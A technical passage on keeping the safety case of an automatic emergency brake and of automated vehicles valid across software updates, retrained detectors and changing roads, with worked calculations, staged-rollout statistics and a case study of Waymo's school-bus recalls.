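The manufacturer sends release 1.1 to 1,000 cars first. These should include every type of hardware in the fleet and be driven in many kinds of weather, so employees' cars in one city would be a poor choice. At 40 km a day each, the 1,000 cars drive 280,000 km in a week.

During that week, the manufacturer counts needless stops as a safety performance indicator, which is a measured quantity with a threshold. Crossing the threshold shows that a claim may be false. If release 1.1 were exactly at the limit of one needless stop per 100,000 km, the cars would average 2.8 stops a week and make seven or more in only about one week in 40. The manufacturer could therefore decide in advance to halt the release at the seventh stop. A version ten times worse than the limit would reach seven stops in about two days.

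Like the road tests before release, the week provides almost no evidence about missed pedestrians, because such failures are rare. A staged release guards well against frequent failures but can't replace the track tests for rare ones.

If the manufacturer halts the release, it also needs a way to undo it. Regulation No. 156 requires that a car can restore the previous version or enter a safe state after a failed or interrupted installation. It doesn't require a way to reverse an update that installs correctly but causes braking faults, as updates from Tesla in 2021 and Volvo in 2025 did.

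If a car returns to release 1.0 after its navigation software has changed, the old brake software may run beside a program that nobody has tested with it. Release 1.0's own safety case may not cover this combination, so the case for release 1.1 should include it.

### One fleet, several cases

Some weeks later, a fleet of 100,000 cars might look like this:

| Group | Cars | Brake software | What the safety case must cover |
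|---|---:|---|---|
| Original camera, updated | 82,000 | 1.1 | The case for release 1.1 |
| Newer camera, updated | 11,000 | 1.1 | The same case, with separate tests of the newer camera |
| Missed the update | 6,000 | 1.0 | The old case, including the problem with reflections |
| Installation failed or parts unknown | 1,000 | Unknown | Nothing, until someone reads the car's configuration |

For the third group, the manufacturer has to add the reflections to the old case as a defeater, because it did not know about this weakness when it released version 1.0. It then has to decide whether 6,000 cars may keep driving despite that doubt. If they may not, it has to reach their owners by letter or through a workshop.

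To sort cars into these groups, the manufacturer needs a record of each car's hardware, software versions, checksums and the result of each installation. Regulation No. 156 requires the manufacturer to list the target vehicles and check that their last known configuration is compatible with the update. This record may be out of date if, for example, a garage has replaced the windscreen and fitted a different camera, so the car should check its own parts before installing anything.

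Separate updates make the number of combinations grow quickly. If five functions on the central computer can each be in their current or previous version, there are 32 software combinations. Two types of camera and two types of computer raise that to 128. If the manufacturer releases all five functions as one package, the total falls to eight. But an urgent fix to one function must wait for the other four or go out with untested changes to them.

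CRISP also addresses this growth with its second hypothesis, that engineers can test one configuration from each group that behaves the same way and lose little ability to find failures. For the emergency brake, two cameras with the same resolution might form such a group, but only if engineers have shown that both also handle glare the same way.

### Redoing only what the change affects

The team could treat most of release 1.0's evidence as valid because it knew what each report depended on. This traceability works best when records are precise. Every update makes a test report obsolete if the report lists only "release 1.0", but if it lists the checksum of the detector's network, the version of the test tool and the type of camera, a program can check whether an update has changed any of them.

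Modular arguments reduce the work further. Release 1.1 relies on the camera's timestamp guarantee in the same way as release 1.0, so the supplier's module can stay as it is. If a new version needed timestamps accurate to 0.1 ms instead of 1 ms, the engineers would find the mismatch by checking the contract, without reading the supplier's whole argument.

Sorokin and colleagues tried to automate the rest for their self-parking car. They wrote its safety argument as a program in Datalog, a language for logical rules, and ran it on the Evidential Tool Bus, a framework that starts testing and analysis tools and stores their results. Each claim is a rule with a list of inputs, such as the requirements or the training data. When an input changes, the framework reruns the directly affected claims. It reruns claims that depend on those only if the new results differ from the old ones. In their example,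 a change to the requirements means rerunning four claims and up to five more.

The trial shows that the mechanism can produce and maintain a small argument. Sorokin and colleagues connected one test tool, wrote the rules by hand and did not prove that the individual claims were valid. For example, they did not establish how confident one could be that the tool had found every failing test.

The framework can follow only the dependencies that someone has written down. In the published program, the claim about the car's controls doesn't list the operational design domain as an input. If the operator opened the system to icy outdoor car parks without changing the requirements, the framework would retest the detector and the complete system but keep the old report on the controls. The navigation update described earlier, which delayed the brake, would go unnoticed for the same reason unless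 the timing claim listed the navigation software as an input.

Automation can also repeat a mistake after every update. The printed code that starts the test tool opens the specification file twice and never opens the file with the operating conditions. This is probably a slip in the listing, but in a working system it would produce test reports for the wrong conditions each time. Engineers should test the connecting code too, for example by deliberately changing an input and checking that the right claims expire.

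Mod2SDV, a new project of companies and research institutes including Germany's Fraunhofer IESE, has the broader aim of automatically identifying which safety documents remain valid after a software change, reusing them, and deriving virtual tests for the rest. The partners also plan to connect real vehicle parts to simulations, even at different sites. idw's announcement, *Fraunhofer IESE Accelerates Safe and Secure Software Updates for Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026), reports no results, so it is not yet clear how much retesting the project will save.

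### Which kilometres still count

Tools can detect that a report describes older software, but they can't determine how well the report's evidence applies to the new version. This limitation matters most for evidence that takes a long time to collect, such as distance driven.

Waymo has the largest record of this kind. By the end of June 2026, its driverless cars had covered more than 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, or 841 fewer, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped. The record also combines many versions of the software.

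Such a total can hide a bad version. Waymo's figures imply about 185 crashes with injuries. If the newest version had driven 5 million of the miles and caused twice as many of these crashes per mile as the average, it would add only three or four crashes, and the overall reduction would still round to 82%. The data files that Waymo (2025) describes in its release notes give the miles by location, but an outsider would need the miles by software version to notice the problem.

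On a strict view, held by Bloomfield and colleagues, tests support a reliability claim only for the version of the software that was tested, so testing must start again with every update. They consider it probably infeasible to reuse older data for machine-learning components, because nobody can explain the models well enough to show what a change has left intact. The road test for needless braking takes 30 days, so a manufacturer with monthly updates would have to run it continuously.

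A manufacturer can instead release the software gradually, so that less confidence is needed at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains the idea for aircraft. An aircraft type might make about 1,000 test flights before certification and hundreds of millions of flights over its life. But the authority initially needs confidence only in the few aircraft that will fly in the first six months. If they fly without a failure, their record is evidence for allowing a larger fleet to fly in the next six months.

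Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, turned this intuition into theorems for self-driving vehicles. A simple calculation shows the principle. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that release 1.1 contains no dangerous fault, and have no idea how often such a fault would cause harm if there were one. If the cars have driven a distance n without harm, the probability that they will drive a further distance m without harm is at least

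the lowest value, over all λ, of [θ + (1 − θ)e^(−λ(n + m))] ÷ [θ + (1 − θ)e^(−λn)],

where θ is the prior confidence of 90% and λ is the unknown rate at which a fault would cause harm. The least favourable fault is rare enough to stay hidden during the first stage and frequent enough to appear in the second.

| Length of the next stage | Guaranteed probability of no harm |
|---|---:|
| Equal to the distance already driven | 97.4% |
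| Three times that distance | 95.1% |
| Ten times that distance | 92.7% |

Without any driving, the guarantee would be 90%. Only the ratio of the two distances matters, so a manufacturer that doubles the total distance at each stage gets more assurance than one that goes from 1,000 cars to the whole fleet. However, the calculation assumes a single unchanged version, so it no longer holds if the software is updated partway through the release.

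To carry evidence across a change, engineers need a reason to believe that the new situation is no worse than the old one. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues develop conservative calculations for software that replaces a version thought to be worse. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to new versions of self-driving vehicles by stating joint prior beliefs about the failure rates before and after the change.

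*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses a worked example to suggest how useful old evidence can be. A self-driving car has operated in a city in winter and will now operate there in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, and 80% confident for each season that the car fails in at most one of 10,000 scenarios. The claim is that it fails in at most one of 1,000 summer scenarios.

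After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can have 84.4% confidence in the claim. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises this to 89.9%. Overall, 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 in summer. More winter driving would help less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is worse. The software stays the same throughout this example, and the three researchers leave updates to future work, so a carmaker can't apply the ratio of 1,000 to 120 to a new release.

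There is an unusually good argument that release 1.1 is no worse than release 1.0 for needless braking. Three consecutive detections always include two, so release 1.1 can brake only in situations where release 1.0 would also have braked. If the engineers have programmed the rule correctly and changed nothing else, the whole road test of release 1.0 still counts as evidence. The complaints suggest that this test included too little rain, and the update does not fill that gap.

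A successful stop for a pedestrian by release 1.0, however, doesn't show that the later braking of release 1.1 would have been enough, although any encounter in which release 1.0 braked too late is still evidence against release 1.1. Engineers can replay the recorded images to find when release 1.1 would have braked. After that moment the car would have been in a different place than in the recording, so they need a simulation or a new track run for the rest. The strict view is therefore largely right for the claim about pedestrians, though too strict for the other claim about this update.

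### When the updates stop

An updatable car's safety case also contains promises about the future. Loba and colleagues describe an argument that the product will stay safe over later releases. A manufacturer might claim, for example, that it repairs serious security weaknesses within 30 days. That claim becomes false when the manufacturer stops writing updates, even though the car has not changed.

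Few owners know when their car will stop receiving updates. Popa (2026), in *Nobody knows how long a software-defined car lasts*, reports that the EU requires five years of updates for phones but sets no period for cars. The average car in the US is 12.8 years old. The electric carmaker Rivian tries to build in enough spare computing capacity for seven to ten years of upgrades, and promises safety and security updates for as long as the customer owns the car.

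Hardware limits can end software support earlier than planned. Tesla said in 2019 that its Hardware 3 computer would deliver full self-driving, but in April 2026 Elon Musk said that cars with that computer need a new one and new cameras to drive without supervision. The manufacturer also doesn't control every part of the system. When the telephone company AT&T switched off its 3G network in 2022, millions of vehicles lost their emergency call functions. If a car depended on such a network for updates, the shutdown would end both the updates and the car's reports of needless stops, so the manufacturer would lose the monitoring that the safety case relies on.

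Approval documents may also become unavailable while cars are still in use. Regulation No. 156 requires them to remain available for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends, which is less than the age of the average American car. The 2026 proposal on identification numbers would make clear that a manufacturer can still extend an approval for registered cars after production has stopped. This would remove a legal obstacle to late updates, but would not require anyone to produce them.

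The manufacturer can prepare for the end of software support by including a support period in the top claim, next to the limits on speed and weather, and writing a separate safety case for the years afterwards. That case would treat the last release as permanent. The manufacturer could disconnect the central computer from the mobile network when support ends, which would close the main route for attackers but also end remote monitoring. It could also switch off automatic emergency braking, which would prevent the system from braking needlessly but leave pedestrians without its protection for the rest of the car's life.

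## What is different when a trained model changes, or the roads around it do?

Release 1.1 of the emergency brake kept the pedestrian detector's network unchanged, so most of the evidence about the detector stayed valid. If release 1.2 replaces that network with one retrained on extra pictures, many of them of people in reflective clothing, engineers can no longer tell from the change itself which results still hold. The safety case can also become false between releases, because streets, cameras and drivers change.

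### Why no part of a retrained network counts as untouched

Change impact analysis works for ordinary code because most lines have no effect on most outcomes. A programmer who changes how the braking software counts images can list every function that uses the count. The effects of retraining a neural network can't be isolated this way, because many of its parameters contribute to the output for any one image and retraining usually adjusts nearly all of them. Adding training pictures to help the detector find road workers can therefore change how it handles a child in a dark coat.

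Developers can freeze the early layers of the network and retrain only the last ones. This usually limits how much the network's behaviour changes, but the last layers produce the output for every image, so retraining them could still affect the detection of any kind of pedestrian.

The analysis still applies to the parts of the system outside the network. If the new network has the same structure as the old one, it performs the same number of operations on each image, and a short measurement should confirm that the brake function still takes at most 60 ms on its own. The contract for the camera's timestamps and the tests of the brake controller also remain valid. But the team has to repeat or justify again everything that depends on what the detector recognises, including the miss rates, the track tests with dummies and the road test for needless braking.

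### A better average with new mistakes

The team runs both detectors on the same 10,000 test images, each of which shows one pedestrian:

| | New detector finds the person | New detector misses the person | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old detector found the person | 9,350 | 150 | 9,500 |
| Old detector missed the person | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The miss rate falls from 5% to 4%, but the new detector misses 150 people whom the old one found, so more than a third of its misses are new. A test report that gives only the two miss rates would not show them.

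Only the 400 images on which the detectors disagree help show which one is better. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split as uneven as 250 to 150 would occur by chance less than once in a million trials. This assumes the images are independent. If they came from 40 encounters with ten similar images each, the real split would be 25 encounters to 15, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time.

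The team also needs to know who the 150 people are. Suppose most of them are children standing beside parked cars:

| Who is in the image | Images | Old misses | New misses | Found by the old detector only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Children beside parked cars | 600 | 30 (5.0%) | 110 (18.3%) | 90 |
| Everyone else | 9,400 | 470 (5.0%) | 290 (3.1%) | 60 |

Release 1.2 would then be better for most pedestrians and much worse for these children. The team could defend the update more easily if the new errors were spread evenly across pedestrians.

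### Limiting the new errors

When a new image classifier gets an image wrong that the old one got right, researchers call the error a "negative flip". Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, reduced these errors by training the new model to agree with the old one, with extra weight on the images that the old model had classified correctly. They reduced them further by using several networks together as the reference model. According to *ELODI* (2022), a paper on the same problem, imitating an old model can make the new one less accurate overall, and running several networks together multiplies the computing time. These experiments measured errors in image labels, so they don't show how many flips would make a car brake too late.

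The manufacturer can set a limit on new errors before it sees the results. For example, it could reject any detector whose miss rate rises by more than half a percentage point for any group on a list fixed in advance. Release 1.2 would fail this test because its miss rate for children rose by more than that. A limit of zero new errors would be too strict because it would block almost every retrained detector, and customers would keep an old one that misses 250 people the new one finds.

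The car could also run both detectors and brake if either reports a person. It would then miss only the 250 people (2.5%) whom neither detects. However, it would also brake for false detections by either one, and running the networks one after the other could make the brake function miss its 100 ms deadline.

Another safeguard is a suite of critical scenarios, in which a miss would probably injure someone. Every release has to pass all of them. The suite should grow whenever a car in use fails in a new way. As with the test data in AMLAS, an independent team should keep some of the scenarios hidden from the developers and replace them regularly.

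In shadow mode, customers' cars run the new detector alongside the old one, but only the old one can apply the brakes. The cars send in the images on which the two disagree. In the example, people would have to examine 400 images instead of 10,000, but they would never see the 250 in which both detectors missed the person. The new detector also competes with the old one for memory, so the manufacturer has to count the resulting delay towards the 35 ms it allows for interference. Cars could avoid this by storing images and processing them while parked.

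After that, the manufacturer can release the update to a small part of the fleet first, as it did with release 1.1. Drivers are another reason for caution. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) found that people learn when they can rely on a system, so an update that makes it more accurate can still make the person and the system perform worse together. A driver whose car has always braked for children outside the local school may react slowly the first time it doesn't.

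Waymo's school-bus recall, described below, shows that a change can cause a new error even in a function that nobody meant to alter.

### When the roads change and the software doesn't

Drift is a gradual change that makes test data less representative of what a system meets in use. New kinds of road user are one cause. If families start carrying children in low boxes on the front of cargo bicycles, a detector trained before then may detect the cyclist but not the child. Authorities also change signs and road markings, which has little effect on automatic emergency braking but a large effect on an automated driving system that has to obey them.

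Sensors age as well. Sand and wiper blades scratch the windscreen in front of the camera, and the scratches scatter light from oncoming headlamps. The test images came from cars with clear glass, so the miss rate measured at night may not apply to an eight-year-old car. Repairs can have a similar effect. According to GlobalAutoRegs, proposed UN guidance on automated driving gives a workshop's failure to follow the manufacturer's repair instructions as an example of a maintenance issue to report.

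A change in drivers' habits can make the top claim false without affecting the detector at all. The earlier limit of one collision per billion kilometres assumed 100 emergencies over that distance in which the driver failed to react, so the detector could fail in 1% of them. Suppose that drivers come to trust the brake and look at their phones more, and the number of emergencies doubles:

200 emergencies × 1% = 2 collisions per billion kilometres.

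The detector is as good as it was at release, and every test report about it is still accurate, but the assumption about drivers is false.

When a claim turns out to be false under certain conditions, the manufacturer can sometimes exclude those conditions before it has a fix. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's robotaxis could slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on higher-speed roads. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on the software. According to the report, all affected cars had the interim update by April 20, 2026. The maker of the emergency brake can't stop its customers from driving in the rain, so it has fewer interim measures available.

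### Indicators tied to claims

To notice such changes, the manufacturer has to measure whether its claims stay true. UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators for this, and the emergency brake's manufacturer already has one, the count of needless stops from the first week of release 1.1. Koopman distinguishes such indicators from ordinary performance figures by their link to a particular claim in the safety case, so the brake needs others for its other claims. The set could look like this:

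| Claim or assumption | Indicator | Possible threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The car rarely brakes without cause | Confirmed needless stops | One per 100,000 km |
| The detector finds people early enough | Share of people first detected too late for a full stop | 1% |
| The camera sees as clearly as in the tests | Sharpness of images of fixed objects, such as the edge of the bonnet | 10% below the value when new |
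| Drivers remain attentive | Emergency stops in which the driver had not begun to brake | 25% above the level in the first year |

Needless stops are a lagging indicator, because someone has already been in danger by the time the manufacturer counts one. The other three are leading indicators, which can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt.

Missed pedestrians are the hardest events to count because the detector leaves no record of them. If the driver brakes, the car's data show only a hard stop. Engineers can search for hard stops where no pedestrian was detected and check the stored images, but they will still miss cases in which the driver didn't brake and the pedestrian jumped aside.

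Leading indicators are useful only if they precede harm. The European Commission presented a test of this to the UN's working group in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The test used SHRP2, an American collection of recordings from ordinary driving, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time left before a collision scored 0.832. The score is the probability that the indicator ranks a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

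These are good scores, but normal driving is so much more common than crashes that most warnings would be false alarms. The indicators are therefore more useful for comparing a fleet's driving from month to month than for judging a single trip. The recordings also show human drivers, and software may get into dangerous situations in other ways.

### What manufacturers must report

UN Regulation No. 185 will require makers of automated driving systems to monitor their vehicles in use and report to the authorities. The draft global text required manufacturers to promptly notify the authority of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodically report broader trends, according to comments to NHTSA by Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation.

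The reports should cover more than crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, proposed guidance lists "systematic or repeated deviations" from the driving requirements as reportable failures and adds that, for some failures, a single report is enough to reveal an unreasonable risk. The experts have also been working on guidance for turning field reports into test scenarios, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers could use these scenarios to extend their fixed suites.

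Some of the rules are still unclear. In October 2026, Britain pointed out that the definition of "critical occurrence" is logically inconsistent. The European Commission proposed leading safety performance indicators, objective and measurable criteria for each class of event, and explicit steps from a finding to corrective action and a review of the approval (GlobalAutoRegs summarises both papers). Until governments agree on such steps, a manufacturer could correctly report a trend and no one would clearly be required to reconsider the approval.

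In the United States, an NHTSA standing order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or Level 2 driver assistance. In 2026 the agency asked to renew the order with streamlined requirements. A robotaxi that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone does not appear in crash reports. Consumer Reports wants crash reports to include further details, such as whether a remote assistant was involved and how many miles the system has driven, because crash counts alone don't give a rate.

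An emergency brake on its own is outside both schemes, so its manufacturer has to decide what to monitor.

### Safety cases that update themselves

If cars send in data every day, engineers might not need to revise the safety case by hand. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), by Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli, proposes a continuous cycle of identifying the most uncertain parts of the argument, monitoring them, analysing the data, and responding by changing the system or the argument.

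Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, automated part of such a cycle. Their method, ENTRUST, works as follows:

1. Before release, engineers verify the controller and write an assurance case with some evidence missing.
2. During use, the software notices a change, such as a failing sensor.
3. It checks the available settings against a mathematical model and selects one that meets the requirements.
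4. It adds the results of this check to the assurance case as the missing evidence.

One example was an underwater vehicle with several sensors. It had to take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements per 10 metres while its sensors used no more than 120 joules. The vehicle had to stop if its controller found no suitable setting within two seconds of a change in a sensor's measurement rate.

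The method produced assurance cases automatically for this underwater vehicle and for a currency trading system, but neither resembles a pedestrian detector. The vehicle's energy use follows from its settings, so software can calculate whether a new setting meets the limit. Nobody has a formula for a detector's miss rate in a new kind of street. Stopping within two seconds is also a poor emergency measure on a motorway. Calinescu and colleagues assume that the requirements are correct, but field data often call them into question.

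Software could update the emergency brake's measured rate of needless stops each night and mark the claim as doubtful when the rate crosses its threshold. People would still have to find the cause and decide whether the rest of the argument still holds.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is extended, and wait until the bus driver switches the signals off. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 after some of its cars stopped correctly for school buses but drove on too early.

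The cause was a feature, separate from bus recognition, that keeps Waymo's cars from obstructing "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the feature did not cause this problem until a release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car moved off. The release had not removed the rule about stopping, so an engineer who traced only changes to that rule would have missed the cause.

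Waymo has not published this part of its safety case, but it would need an argument along these lines:

- Claim: A car that has stopped for a school bus stays stopped until the bus switches off its signals.
  - Recognition: The software recognises the active signals.
  - Priority: No other driving goal overrides the wait.
  - Remote help: A wrong answer from a remote assistant cannot end the wait.

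The August release made the priority claim false. The first known case was on September 22, about a week after Waymo deployed the release widely. A car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued while the stop arm was still out. The car received no citation, and Waymo found the event through its own monitoring. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and identified the cause. The company sent out a fix between November 5 and 17, after what it described as successful validation.

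Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault. NHTSA put its cars' driving at about two million miles a week, which works out to roughly one citation per 1.4 million miles. At that rate, a test fleet that drove 500,000 miles before release would have had only a 30% chance of receiving at least one citation. The fault occurred more often than that, because some events brought no citation. Even so, a staged test with a stationary school bus would have been a much easier way to look for it.

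The staged release of the fix also had a drawback. Austin's school district complained that five violations occurred after Waymo's November 5 letter assuring it that updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The rollout began that day, so some of the cars involved may still have been running the faulty version.

Waymo filed the recall on December 10 for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. On January 12, 2026, another of its cars passed a school bus that was picking up students in Austin, though nobody was hit. This time the car had stopped and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading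 Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators.

Tests of the November fix could not have prevented this, because the remote-help claim failed, not the priority claim. The fix could have worked as intended while the main claim remained false. New evidence therefore has to address the main claim, for example through staged encounters in which a tester deliberately gives the car the wrong answer.

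Five human drivers passed the same bus. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often people do this before deciding on the recall. The comparison does little to support the claim, because the standard in the new UN rules is a competent and careful driver, who would stay stopped.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy had been adequate. Most of the incidents came after Waymo had reported the fix as complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices and reports it.

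Later that month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for two other faults. The cars could enter closed freeway lanes, and they sometimes failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The hand-signal fault may have had a different cause from the bus fault. But after the first recall, a reviewer could have asked for evidence on every situation in which a car has to wait until someone lets it proceed.

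### Who decides to stop the fleet

Waymo itself made the main decisions about its school-bus fault, and its cars kept running throughout. Its Field Safety Committee approved the fix on October 30, 38 days after the first known event, and its Safety Board decided on the recall on December 2.

Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when students were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo declined because it believed its software fixes were sufficient (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). It has accepted limits in other cases, such as restricting freeway driving while it developed a remedy for cars that entered closed construction zones.

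Governments can overrule a manufacturer, but often only after something has gone wrong. California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the 2023 crash in San Francisco. NHTSA can order a recall, but it first has to investigate and hear the company's arguments. In addition to the remote shutdown in the new UN rules, the European Commission has proposed that manufacturers prepare an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

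The safety case should therefore state in advance who decides, which threshold triggers the decision, how many hours that person has to decide, and exactly what will stop. That person should not be responsible for revenue or the release schedule. A limited measure, such as a pause during school hours, is easier to order quickly than a complete shutdown.

For the emergency brake, stopping the fleet means switching off automatic braking while the cars stay on the road, which is also risky. Suppose release 1.2 brakes needlessly at ten times the limit in a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive 15,000 km a year. The fleet would make about 2,900 needless stops in one week. If the manufacturer switched the brake off for that week, about three drivers who failed to react to a pedestrian would have no automatic braking to help them. If more than one needless stop in 1,000 injures someone, leaving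 the brake on would probably injure more people than switching it off. Returning the cars to release 1.1 would be better than either, provided the manufacturer has kept that version's safety case up to date.
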